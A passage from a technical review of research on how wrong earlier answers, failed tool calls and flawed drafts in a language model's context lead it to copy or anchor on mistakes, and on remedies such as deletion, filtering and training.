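On average the probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and the copying term made up 83 percent of the harm. The meaning term was positive for all six models, so the meaning of the error message also made things slightly worse. Gumaan suggests this is because explaining an error means naming the tool and the argument again. Another possibility is that "Call recorded." prompts the model to move on to the next step, while an error prompts it to try something similar again. If so, the neutral message isn't quite neutral, and a control in which the message reported success has the same weakness.

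The second environment was program repair, tested on the three smallest models. The failed action was a Python function with one deliberate bug, and the error message came from the Python interpreter. The log-probability of the failed action rose by about as much per token as in the first environment. This time the error message did lower the faulty program's log-probability, but for SmolLM2-360M by only 0.7 nats, while copying raised it by 71.

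Other variations also fit the copying explanation. Shortening the error message, or adding a hint about the right argument, made no measurable difference to the probability of repeating the failed call. Quoting the call again in the message, as many error reports do, raised the log-probability of repeating it by a further 0.7 nats. Letting the same call fail twice added 3.3 nats.

However, the three SmolLM2 models account for nearly all of the exact repeats. For Qwen3-0.6B, the failed call's log-probability rose by 21.5 nats, but the model still never chose it. This could happen because the damaged calls were extremely unlikely to begin with. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so for a mistake the model would already make half the time, it can rise by at most 0.69 nats. Gumaan used artificial mistakes so that every model faced identical cases, which is reasonable, but the 1.03 nats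 per token describes the copying of mistakes that the models would rarely have made.

The effect is also weaker in larger models. In the SmolLM2 family, it falls from 1.21 nats per token in the smallest model to 0.71 in the largest. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

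### Four remedies

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, using greedy decoding and allowing up to six steps per task. The arrangements differ in what the program does after a call fails. All figures are percentages.

| After a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 42 | 31 | 29 |
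| Keep both, with an instruction not to repeat | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Keep both, and ban the failed string | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Use the description and the ban | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Delete the call and the message | 33 | 80 | 67 |

The description is a short note that the program writes without using a model, such as one stating that attempt 1 failed because an argument name was not recognised. On the fixed cases, it removed 76 percent of the rise in log-probability. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit comes from leaving out the failed call. In the free runs, the description roughly halved repetition, but there were only 24 tasks, so this could be chance.

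During decoding, whenever the model has written all but the last token of a banned string, the program sets the probability of that last token to zero. Blocking the first token would also block the corrected call, which often starts the same way. The ban clearly reduced repetition, but it didn't make the model work through the problem again. In one run, the model wrote the same failing call with a piece of the error message added as an extra argument.

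The instruction told the model: "Do not repeat a call that has already failed". On the fixed cases, it left the probability of repeating where it was. Gumaan connects this to evidence that naming something in a prohibition makes it more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports such a rise in just over a quarter of the cases where a model used a word it had been told to avoid. But this instruction doesn't name the failed call, so that explanation fits only loosely. The model did solve 14 tasks instead of 10 with the instruction, for reasons that the experiment can't identify. (A later passage of the paper describes the instruction as increasing repetition and the description as raising success. The paper's own table shows the opposite in both cases.)

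Deletion did worst because removing the failed call and its message restores the exact prompt that produced the failure. With greedy decoding, the same prompt always gives the same output, so the model writes the same call again until it runs out of steps. If the model chose tokens with some randomness, a new attempt could turn out differently.

That matters because researchers had recommended deleting failed attempts from the prompt. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a task as T tool calls that must all succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ if the prompt is clean and with a higher probability ε₁ if it contains a failed attempt, so the whole attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε₀)^T in the first case and (1 − ε₁)^T in the second. Gumaan reports that the model fits data from a benchmark of real software bugs when ε₁ is about 7.1 times ε₀. For illustration, if a task takes five calls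 and ε₀ is 2 percent, an attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time with a clean prompt and 47 percent of the time with the failed attempt in view. Clearing the prompt is the right choice under those assumptions, but they treat each attempt as a new random draw, and a model using greedy decoding repeats the same attempt whenever it gets the same prompt.

Deletion did help in one larger test. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) interrupted the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B partway through tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and edited its history without changing the state of the simulation. Inserting one failed action with its error message lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, while a neutral insertion of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 2.3. Deleting one real failure raised it by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Unlike the office experiment,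 this one edited the history at a fixed point in the run, so other steps may have followed the deleted failure, leaving a prompt different from the one that produced it. Wang and colleagues measured only success, so the failures may have lowered it in some way other than copying.

### Scores beside stored attempts

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the effect of the verdict in a different way and on larger models. In their setup, the model retries a problem with its earlier attempts in the prompt, each followed by a score. For programming problems, the score is the share of tests the program passed.

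One experiment measured copying by showing Qwen3.5-9B ten of its own programs for a problem, sampling 500 new programs in each condition, and counting how many had the same structure as one of the ten.

| What the model saw | New programs that match a stored one |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 16.3% |
| Ten programs without scores | 34.3% |
| Ten programs with their true scores | 30.5% |
| Ten programs with flipped scores | about 29% |
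| Ten programs, all scored zero | about 27% |
| True scores and an instruction to try a different direction | about 30% |
| A written summary of the attempts instead of the programs | about 12% |

The model reproduces 16.3 percent of its earlier programs without being shown any, because it wrote them. Showing it the ten programs doubles that share, and the share barely falls when all ten are marked as complete failures.

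True scores made the model less likely to repeat its worst stored program and more likely to repeat its best. The worst program appeared in 0.7 percent of new attempts when the model saw no stored programs, 3.1 percent when it saw them without scores, and 2.5 percent when it saw them with true scores. Kwon and colleagues put the effect of the score at no more than about 14 percent of the effect of showing the program, but they based that comparison on the worst program. The best program's rate rose from 1.1 to 1.8 percent when they showed it and to 3.0 percent when they added the scores, so the scores had a larger effect than showing the program. Position mattered more than either, as moving the best program to the end of the list raised its rate from 3.0 to 13.2 percent.

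Despite this copying, on two programming benchmarks and ScienceWorld, a text game based on school science, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher on average with its earlier attempts in the prompt than without them. Flipping the scores lowered results slightly on the programming problems, while random scores, or none at all, gave about the same results as true ones. These comparisons are quite uncertain. On one programming benchmark, true scores could be anywhere from 4 points worse to 10 points better than random ones. In ScienceWorld, flipping did lower results when words such as "failure" and "partial success" replaced the numbers, so a verdict in words may affect the model more than a number.

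They also ran six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 60 programming problems each, with the same five stored programs in every condition. Of the 360 pairs of model and problem, 213 showed no gain over working without history, 133 gained but did as well or better with random or flipped scores, and 14 (3.9 percent) gained and did best with true scores. The last number overstates the models' indifference to scores. If scores had no effect and there were no ties, true scores would come first by chance in about a third of the 147 pairs that gained, or 49. They came first in only 14, probably because many problems ended in a tie, which the classification counts as indifference.

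### From a retry to a new problem

Both studies concern retries. On a new problem, only the parts that the old and new answers share, such as an option letter, a label or a stock phrase, can carry over word for word.

Yan and colleagues showed copying across different problems, using multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They put five solved questions in the prompt and rearranged the options so that the correct answer was always D. On new questions whose answer was A, B or C, accuracy fell from 63.4 percent with no examples to 58.1 percent. On questions whose answer was D, it rose from 52.3 to 77.2 percent. The four letters were equally common in the test, and the gain on D outweighed the losses on the other three, so overall accuracy rose from about 60.6 to 62.8 percent.

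The examples in that experiment were all correct, so the model had no feedback against the letter D. If a model had instead answered B to three questions and been marked wrong each time, the measurements on retries suggest that B would still become more likely on the fourth. This is a conjecture, since neither retry study scored an old wrong answer as a reply to a different question. The corrective gain for B on the fourth question would be easy to compute, in the same way as for a failed tool call.

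The closest evidence from Kwon and colleagues is a test that used stored programs from a different problem. Scores on one programming benchmark averaged 0.12, compared with 0.25 when the programs came from the same problem. No run left out the stored programs entirely, so the comparison can't show whether the unrelated ones did harm or just failed to help.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to the strongest models. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, reports that in 13 of the 47 failed runs analyzed, Gemini 3 Pro Preview kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. So the symptom occurs in a large model, but the analysis doesn't establish that copying caused it.

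A model's size may not predict whether it copies. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models a small grammar of invented words. The prompt defines separate endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", and shows three of the four combinations of size and number on made-up words. The model must then produce the fourth combination on a new word. It can apply the definitions, or it can wrongly reuse the ending from the most similar example. Six models strongly favored the copied ending, eight favored the correct one, and three fell in between. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters applied the rule.

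When they disabled the heads that favoured copying, the copied ending became less likely, but the models that had copied still couldn't produce the correct one. If the same holds for wrong answers in a history, some models copy because they have no better answer. Removing the old answer would then stop the copying but leave accuracy unchanged, which is roughly what happened when Gumaan banned the failed calls.

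## Anchoring: how flawed reasoning shapes the next solution

The term "anchoring" comes from psychology, where Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used it in 1974 to describe how people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. Banning repeated strings doesn't prevent anchoring in a language model, because the model might still set up the same equation with different letters, or choose the same strategy for a puzzle and fail at the same point.

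### Wrong drafts and an instruction to check them

In *Contextual Drag*, Yun Cheng and three colleagues at Princeton University tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about code, and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. Because of cost, they tested the three commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) only on the mathematics.

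For each task, the drafts were wrong solutions from the three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that did best alone. A tested model therefore sometimes saw its own mistake and sometimes another model's. The drafts left out the long chains of thought behind the solutions. The researchers kept only problems that the three models had solved at least twice and failed at least twice. In AIME 2025, 13 of the 30 problems qualified.

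Each model made 16 attempts at every problem, both with no drafts and with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. Models given drafts had to check each one step by step, label it "Correct" or "Incorrect", and then write a complete solution, reusing any sound ideas. The table shows percent accuracy on the 13 AIME problems. The number in an open-weight model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

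| Model | Alone | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 11.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B was correct in 108 of 208 attempts when it worked alone and in 39 when it was given a wrong draft. GPT-5 fell from 182 correct attempts to 170, a drop of fewer attempts than the 16 it made at a single problem. On two of the other mathematics sets, one wrong draft changed GPT-5's accuracy by only about a point, down on one and up on the other. The effect on the strongest models was small, but it's hard to say how small from this evidence.

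The paper's confidence intervals don't help much, because they are too narrow to be right. On the science questions of GPQA, each model made 2,112 attempts, which gives a sampling error of roughly one point, but the paper reports a 95 percent interval of ±0.13 for GPT-OSS-120B. (Gemini 2.5 Pro also has exactly the same three AIME 2025 scores as Gemini 3 Pro, which may be a copying error in the table.)

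The largest losses came on the Game of 24, where Qwen3-32B's score fell from 78.5 percent without a draft to 25.5 percent with two wrong drafts. Some losses on multiple-choice questions were almost as large. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions with four options each, Qwen3-32B scored 70.6 percent without a draft, 40.5 percent with one wrong draft and 22.0 percent with two, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

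### Measuring how close a new solution stays

Cheng and colleagues tested directly whether a model followed the draft's reasoning, which a fall in accuracy doesn't show. They used the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four given whole numbers from 1 to 13, using each once, into an expression that equals 24.

Every such expression is a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. Take the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, and suppose that the wrong draft is (7 + 8 ÷ 8) × 4, which equals 32:

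```
      ×
     / \
    +   4
   / \
  7   ÷
     / \
    8   8
```

The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where a change inserts a node, deletes a node or relabels one. Here are two correct solutions to the puzzle:

- (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 = 24 is at distance 1 from the draft, because relabelling + as − is enough.
- 7 × 8 − 8 × 4 = 24 is at distance 5. The top × becomes −, the + and the ÷ disappear, and two new × nodes come in.

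For each puzzle, the researchers measured how far a model's solutions were from the wrong draft when it wrote them with and without the draft in view. Across the models, the solutions were clearly closer to the draft when the model could see it. This was still true when the researchers removed the sentence in the prompt that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas, so the models weren't just acting on that permission.

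Staying close to a wrong draft can be the right choice, since sometimes the draft needs only one repair, as the solution at distance 1 shows. But accuracy on the same puzzles fell a lot, for example from 78.3 to 41.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, so staying close was often a bad choice. A more direct test would have been to check whether the attempts that stayed closest to the draft were also the ones that failed, which the averages don't show.

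### Drafts that the model knows to be wrong

The models may have failed to notice the errors. Two further tests addressed this possibility. In the first, the prompt repeatedly labeled the draft "INCORRECT" and warned the model not to copy its final answer. The second was an after-the-fact analysis of only the attempts in which the model had itself marked the draft "Incorrect".

The table shows these results for AIME 2025, along with those for a variant in which the prompt contained the draft but no instruction to check it.

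| Model | Alone | Draft, asked to check | Draft, not asked to check | Draft labelled wrong | Model found the error itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 71.4 | 80.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8 | 52.4 | 46.6 | 56.2 | 83.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 34.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 46.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 46.6 | 17.7 | 43.3 |
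| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 19.2 | 30.8 | 44.3 |

The label helped the Nemotron and Qwen models. Qwen3-32B, for instance, recovered about two thirds of what it had lost. The label didn't help GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with it than without it.

GPT-OSS-20B has the largest loss on AIME 2025, 33 points, but it recovers 28 of them when the prompt includes the wrong draft without asking the model to check it. So most of this loss comes from the checking task, not from seeing a wrong draft. The same change recovers 24 of 34 points on AIME 2024, but only 10 of 30 on GPQA. Other models benefit from checking on some tasks. Nemotron-32B, for example, scored 49.4 percent on GPQA when it had to check the draft and 39.4 percent when it didn't.

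Checking could do harm if the model wrongly approves a draft, since the prompt lets it adopt a draft it judges correct. A rough bound suggests this happened often. GPT-OSS-20B solved 43.3 percent of the AIME 2025 attempts in which it caught the error, and 18.8 percent of all attempts. If every attempt counts equally in both averages, it caught the error in at most 43 percent of attempts (0.188 ÷ 0.433). In the rest, it either approved the wrong draft or gave no usable verdict.

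The last column makes the models look better than they are, because the attempts in which a model spots the error tend to be its better ones. (For Qwen3-8B it also covers only 8 of the 13 problems.) Even so, on HMMT 2024, another competition set, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 16.4 percent of the attempts in which it had correctly rejected the draft, compared with 40.2 percent without a draft. This is the best evidence in the paper that a model can correctly reject a solution and still do worse for having read it. Nemotron-7B, by contrast, did better after rejecting a draft than without one on seven of the eight tasks, so some models can apparently benefit from a mistake they have identified.

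Results differ on multiple-choice questions, as they do for any retry, because labelling an answer wrong rules out an option. When the draft was labelled wrong, Qwen3-32B scored 80.5 percent on MMLU-Redux, ten points more than it scored alone.

### Why repeated refinement can lower accuracy

In methods such as *Self-Refine*, each new answer becomes the draft for the next round. When Cheng and colleagues ran this loop with GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy gradually fell. When the same model solved each problem several times independently and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily.

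A short calculation shows how this can happen. Write p for the share of answers that are right in one round, c for the chance of a right answer after a right draft, and r for the chance of a right answer after a wrong one. The share in the next round is

p′ = c·p + r·(1 − p)

On the AIME 2025 problems, GPT-OSS-20B starts with an accuracy of 51.9 percent (p = 0.519). It scores only 73.6 percent with a correct draft in the prompt (c = 0.736) and 18.8 percent with a wrong one (r = 0.188). At these rates, the first round of refinement would spoil about 14 right answers in every 100 problems and repair about 9 wrong ones. Accuracy would fall to 47.2 percent, then to 44.6, and settle near r/(1 − c + r), or about 41.6 percent. This is only an illustration, because it treats all problems as equally hard and assumes that the model's own drafts affect it like those in the experiment. It does show that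 accuracy can fall over several rounds even if the model doesn't become more confused, as long as each round spoils more right answers than it repairs wrong ones.

The value of c is striking on its own, because GPT-OSS-20B gave a wrong answer a quarter of the time even when it was shown a correct solution and allowed to use it.

### Cleaning the draft

The researchers tried two ways to repair the prompt before the model solves the problem. In the first, the model rewrites the draft to fix its mistakes, and only the rewritten version goes into a new prompt. In the second, the model writes a general plan from the problem alone, then picks out the draft's steps that are correct and fit the plan. Only those steps go into a new prompt.

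The table gives accuracy on HMMT 2025. Neither method's final step tells the model to check, so the fair comparison is with an untouched draft that the model wasn't told to check.

| Model | Alone | Untouched draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1 | 51.2 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 53.0 | 68.8 | 59.2 |
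| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3 | 36.6 | 38.7 | 42.9 |

Rewriting the draft and filtering it both beat leaving it untouched here for every model, but rewriting was unreliable elsewhere. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6 percent alone, 27.0 percent with a rewritten draft and 58.4 percent with a filtered one. Cheng and colleagues think the flawed draft also harms the rewriting, because the model sees the draft while rewriting. Filtering starts from a plan the model wrote before it saw the draft.

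Deleting the draft is a harder baseline for developers to beat, because it takes no extra model calls and restores the accuracy the model has alone. Across the six models and eight tasks, filtering beat deletion in 19 of 48 cases and rewriting did so in 12, often by a point or two. Filtering takes three model calls per problem and rewriting takes two. Nemotron-32B gained nearly 12 points on HMMT 2025, which suggests that a wrong solution can contain useful steps, but in most cases it would have been better to start again.

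### Training a fresh start

Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again by itself, using 80,000 examples of reasoning that they constructed. In half of them the draft was wrong, and the example joined the model's own check, which ended in the verdict "Incorrect", to a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. In the other half the draft was right, and the example went from a successful check straight to the draft's answer.

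| Accuracy in percent | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft, before training | 17.5 | 18.8 | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Wrong draft, after training | 40.6 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Correct draft, before training | 73.1 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 76.8 |
| Correct draft, after training | 50.6 | 49.0 | 44.9 | 49.1 |

The training raised accuracy after a wrong draft by 9 points on average, mostly because of gains on AIME 2024, and lowered accuracy after a correct draft by 25 points. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if at least 73 percent of the drafts are wrong. The loss is surprising because half the training examples taught the model to reuse a correct draft. Cheng and colleagues suggest that learning to reset also made the model less willing to use good material. The training may instead have made the model worse in general, but the results don't include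 its accuracy on problems given alone, which would settle the question.

The researchers also tried a more standard method, reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. It helped less, raising accuracy after a wrong draft by 2 to 5 points.

### Wrong answers without any reasoning

The drafts in these experiments were full solutions. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler setup. The prompt contains a problem and a wrong answer to it, with no feedback, and then repeats the problem. The wrong answer appears either as the model's own earlier reply, sometimes several times, or as a suggestion from the user ("I think the correct answer is ..."). The name refers to a model getting stuck in a narrow set of answers.

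The mathematics test used 43 problems about shapes, with 50 attempts at each. The wrong answer was the model's own most frequent mistake, or a random whole number up to 100 if the model never made one.

| Model | Alone | After two wrong replies | After a wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |

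The paper's summary reports relative drops of 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in programming, averaged over the three models and the two kinds of wrong answer. The mathematics drop is about 21 percentage points, but it varied widely by model. When given earlier replies presented as their own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5 points and GPT-4.1 lost 29.

In this test the earlier reply is only a number, so there is no reasoning to anchor on, and copying could account for most of the loss. Results on smaller models are consistent with copying. Seven open-weight models answered GPQA questions after a randomly chosen wrong option had appeared ten times as their own earlier reply. That option made up 75 to 99 percent of their wrong answers, compared with the third expected if errors were random. The loss also grew with repetition. Qwen3-4B scored 40.9 percent on GPQA questions alone, 22.2 percent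 after one wrong reply and 15.2 percent after five. On ARC, an easier set of school science questions, five wrong replies lowered its score by less than 2 points.

The programming tests come closer to true anchoring. For each of five problems, Nam and colleagues wrote a solution that used a different approach from a model's usual one and put it in the prompt. One problem involved splitting a string into dictionary words. The usual approach is to fill in a table of partial results, but the supplied solution used recursion, in which a function calls itself on a smaller part of the string. GPT-4.1 used recursion in none of its 50 attempts without the supplied solution, and in all 50 after seeing that solution as its own earlier reply.

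The supplied solution, as printed, calls a function by a name it never defines. After seeing it, GPT-4.1 and Claude followed its recursive plan but wrote their own code, which doesn't have this bug. They were anchored to the plan even though they didn't copy the code. This did no harm here because recursion also solves the problem. If the plan couldn't work, the same habit would produce a wrong answer that didn't look copied.

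To counter this, Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning in which a program checks each final answer, and they put wrong answers into the training prompts so that the model earned a reward only by ignoring them. Compared with the same training without the planted errors, accuracy rose by 43 percent after earlier wrong replies and by 60 percent after wrong suggestions from the user, averaged over three small models and six sets of questions. These are again relative gains, and some of the baselines are very low. With a wrong suggestion in the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.6 percent on ARC before either kind of training, 14.4 percent after training without planted errors and 91.5 percent after training with them, so much of the difference between the two trained models comes from the harm done by training without the errors.

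Adding errors to the training helped Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, a lot on questions about people's motives but very little on GPQA. After three wrong replies, it scored 16.2 percent on GPQA with ordinary training and 17.7 percent with errors added, both far below the 40.9 percent it scored with no wrong replies in its context.

The training also did little for models that were retrying after their own real mistakes. Qwen3-4B reached 54.0 percent on GPQA at the third attempt whether or not it had been trained with errors, although Gemma-2-2B, the weakest model, did gain. Nam and colleagues explain that the training keeps a misleading prompt from undermining an ability the model already has, and a model that fails a problem by itself lacks that ability. They did not test the trained models with correct answers in the prompt, the condition in which the Princeton training hurt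 performance.

### A sliding puzzle

*EvaLearn* includes a case that looks like anchoring from one problem to another, although it presents the case as an example of learning from experience. DeepSeek-R1 has to solve a sliding puzzle after seeing an earlier puzzle and its answer. The letter M marks the blank, and a move such as Up swaps the blank with the tile above it.

```
Start        Goal
= % j i      % 1 j i
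* 1 ? f      = 8 ? f
N M n Z      * F n Z
F 8 0 t      N M 0 t
```

DeepSeek-R1 reuses the pattern of moves from the earlier answer. Its third Up is illegal because the blank starts in the third row and the first two Ups already take it to the top. The final board does not match the goal.

The puzzle has a short solution: Down, Left, Up, Up, Up, Right, Down, Down, Down. The first five moves take the blank to the top left corner, and the last four take it to its place in the bottom row.

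```
After five moves      After nine moves
M % j i               % 1 j i
= 1 ? f               = 8 ? f
* 8 n Z               * F n Z
N F 0 t               N M 0 t
```

No solution is shorter, because the seven misplaced tiles have to travel nine squares in total and each move shifts one tile by one square. The correct solution also contains three Ups, but they are legal only because a Down before them puts the blank in the bottom row.

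The transcript fits the idea that the model carried over a plan without checking it against the new board. But it is only one answer from one of the 102 sequences of problems behind DeepSeek-R1's average drop on logical reasoning, so it can't explain that drop by itself. The model also fails more than half of these problems when it gets them alone, so it might have made the same illegal move with no history. Finding out would require running the same puzzle many times without the earlier answer.

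### What would show anchoring between different problems

All the controlled evidence for anchoring comes from retries. *Contextual Drag* and *Pigeonholing* both give the model the same problem again, so the old solution is always about the same numbers and question. On a new problem, the effect could be weaker, because the old plan fits less well and the model may drop it. It could also be stronger, because feedback on the old problem doesn't show that the plan will fail on the new one.

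The Game of 24 would be a good way to test whether anchoring carries over between problems. The prompt would contain one puzzle with a wrong answer, then a second puzzle with different numbers. For each first puzzle, researchers would prepare two wrong answers of equal length that follow different plans, such as multiplying two pairs and subtracting, or building up a single factor of 24, and choose one at random for the prompt. They would then check which plan the second solution follows, comparing only the operations in the expression trees, since the numbers differ. If the new solutions shift towards whichever plan was in the prompt, anchoring does carry over.

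A shift in plan may be harmless, so accuracy needs a further comparison. Half of the second puzzles should be solvable with the plan in the prompt and half should not. If accuracy falls below the zero-shot baseline only on the puzzles the plan can't solve, the plan caused the loss. If it falls equally on both halves, the cause is something else about the prompt, such as its length or the presence of another problem.

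## Which earlier answers help: successes against failures

A developer who shows a model its earlier answers has to decide whether to include the wrong ones. *StreamBench* (Wu et al., 2024) compared the options by giving models a long series of different problems with a verdict on every answer, then building the prompts for later problems from all the records, only the wrong answers, or only the right ones. The models are long out of date, but the experiment tests new problems, whereas most of the more recent evidence comes from retries.

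### A stream of problems with verdicts

Wu and colleagues took seven existing test sets, each with 750 to 2,147 problems, and put each set in a fixed random order. After every answer a program returned a verdict, which the prompt expressed as "Your answer is correct" or "Your answer is not correct". They compared three ways of using the history:

- recent records, meaning the latest 16 records with their verdicts (4 on DS-1000 and HotpotQA, to fit GPT-3.5's context window);
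- similar records, the same number, which the program fetched from a memory because their problems resembled the new one;
- correct answers only, where the memory stored just the problems the model had solved, with its own answers and no verdicts.

The table shows average accuracy in percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fixed demonstrations | Recent records | Similar records | Correct answers only |
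|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (database queries) | 67.9 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 74.6 |
| CoSQL (database queries) | 50.6 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 55.1 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 29.6 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 35.3 |
| DS-1000 (Python programming) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 41.3 |
| ToolBench (calls to tools) | 61.4 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 71.3 |
| DDXPlus (medical diagnosis) | 52.9 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 54.0 | 70.6 |
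| HotpotQA (questions on documents) | 48.5 | 53.1 | 51.4 | 52.6 | 54.8 |

Keeping only the correct answers worked best on every test set, but records that included mistakes still beat the zero-shot baseline on six of the seven, so negative transfer was the exception.

On DS-1000, average accuracy fell with recent records, but the effect varied by model. GPT-3.5 fell from 41.5 to 27.2 percent, Gemini barely changed (33.2 to 33.1), and Claude rose from 38.4 to 41.0. On 1,000 problems, GPT-3.5's loss is more than six times the standard error. Wrong answers may not be the whole cause, because GPT-3.5 also fell to 33.3 percent with fixed, correct demonstrations. Its own correct answers did not lower its score (41.9 percent).

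Wu and colleagues then separated the records of correct answers from those of wrong ones. Prompts with only correct answers consistently raised accuracy, while prompts with only wrong answers lowered it, sometimes below the zero-shot baseline. They conclude that telling a model its answer was wrong does not help it learn from the mistake.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the design supports. No condition showed the wrong answers without their verdicts, so the verdicts may have reduced the harm without removing it. The problems a model fails are also harder on average, so a prompt full of failures contains harder problems. A cleaner test would collect several answers to each earlier problem and show either a right or a wrong one, keeping the problem the same. Wu and colleagues couldn't do this because they set the models to give the same answer every time.

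Still, one reason to expect this result is that a correct answer can carry more information than a wrong one. In DDXPlus, where the model chooses among 49 diagnoses, a correct record gives the patient's diagnosis, while a record marked wrong rules out one and leaves 48. Dropping the wrong answers also helped most in DDXPlus.

Wu and colleagues also tried two newer models. GPT-4o improved from 54.9 to 59.4 percent on DS-1000 and from 70.6 to 92.0 percent on DDXPlus when its prompt included its own correct answers. They didn't run GPT-4o with full records, so it is unknown whether including its mistakes would have hurt its performance.

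### Keeping only the rewarded answers

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, by Giovanni Monea and three colleagues, tests the same choice on much longer histories. "Bandit" means that each episode consists of one answer and one reward. The model has to label short texts, such as by matching a bank customer's message to one of 77 intents like "declined transfer". The prompt doesn't list the labels.

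The simplest version, called Naive, works like this:

1. Start with an empty history.
2. Take a new text and put the whole history in front of it.
3. Have the model choose a label.
4. Compare it with the correct label, and put the verdict into words.
5. Add the text, the label and the verdict to the history, and return to step 2. Once the context window is full, drop the oldest episodes.

Naive+ changes step 5 so that only correct answers enter the history. Stochastic also stores only correct answers, but in step 2 it includes each stored episode with a probability of one in ten, so the prompt differs every time.

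The table shows the accuracy (%) of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 held-out texts, before learning and after 10,000 episodes (5,000 for the TREC sets). The last column is an upper limit, with as many correctly labelled examples as fit in the context window.

| Task | Labels | Zero-shot | Naive | Naive+ | Stochastic | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 84.6 |
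| CLINC150 | 150 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 94.4 |
| NLU | 68 | 33.8 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 70.6 | 84.4 |
| TREC | 6 | 47.6 | 41.2 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 87.2 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 23.8 | 29.0 | 61.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

With Naive, Llama ended below its zero-shot accuracy on three of the five tasks. So did Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 14.6 to 1.4 percent on TREC-fine. Naive+, which removes the wrong answers, raised Llama's accuracy by 24 to 59 points over zero-shot. Naive+ also chose its labels with more randomness, but more randomness did not fix Naive. Using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem either. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy under Naive tended to fall over time on four of the five tasks.

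Monea and colleagues attribute Naive's failure to the wrong answers in the prompt, and stress that the model must explore by trying labels it has not used. Llama starts with about one correct answer in six on Banking77, so about five of every six early records contain a wrong label. The feedback then repeats that label, as in "The answer 'verify top up' is wrong!" If text in the prompt becomes more probable, as in the copying experiments, the model will tend to choose labels it has already used wrongly, and each new mistake will add another such record. The copying explanation is a conjecture, because Monea and colleagues didn't measure copying. Over the whole run, Llama made 8,755 mistakes with Naive and 4,358 with Naive+.

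Further runs with Llama varied what the history contained. "Whole history" is the Naive arrangement, and "random tenth" is the Stochastic one.

| What the prompt draws on | Banking77, whole history | Banking77, random tenth | CLINC150, whole history | CLINC150, random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
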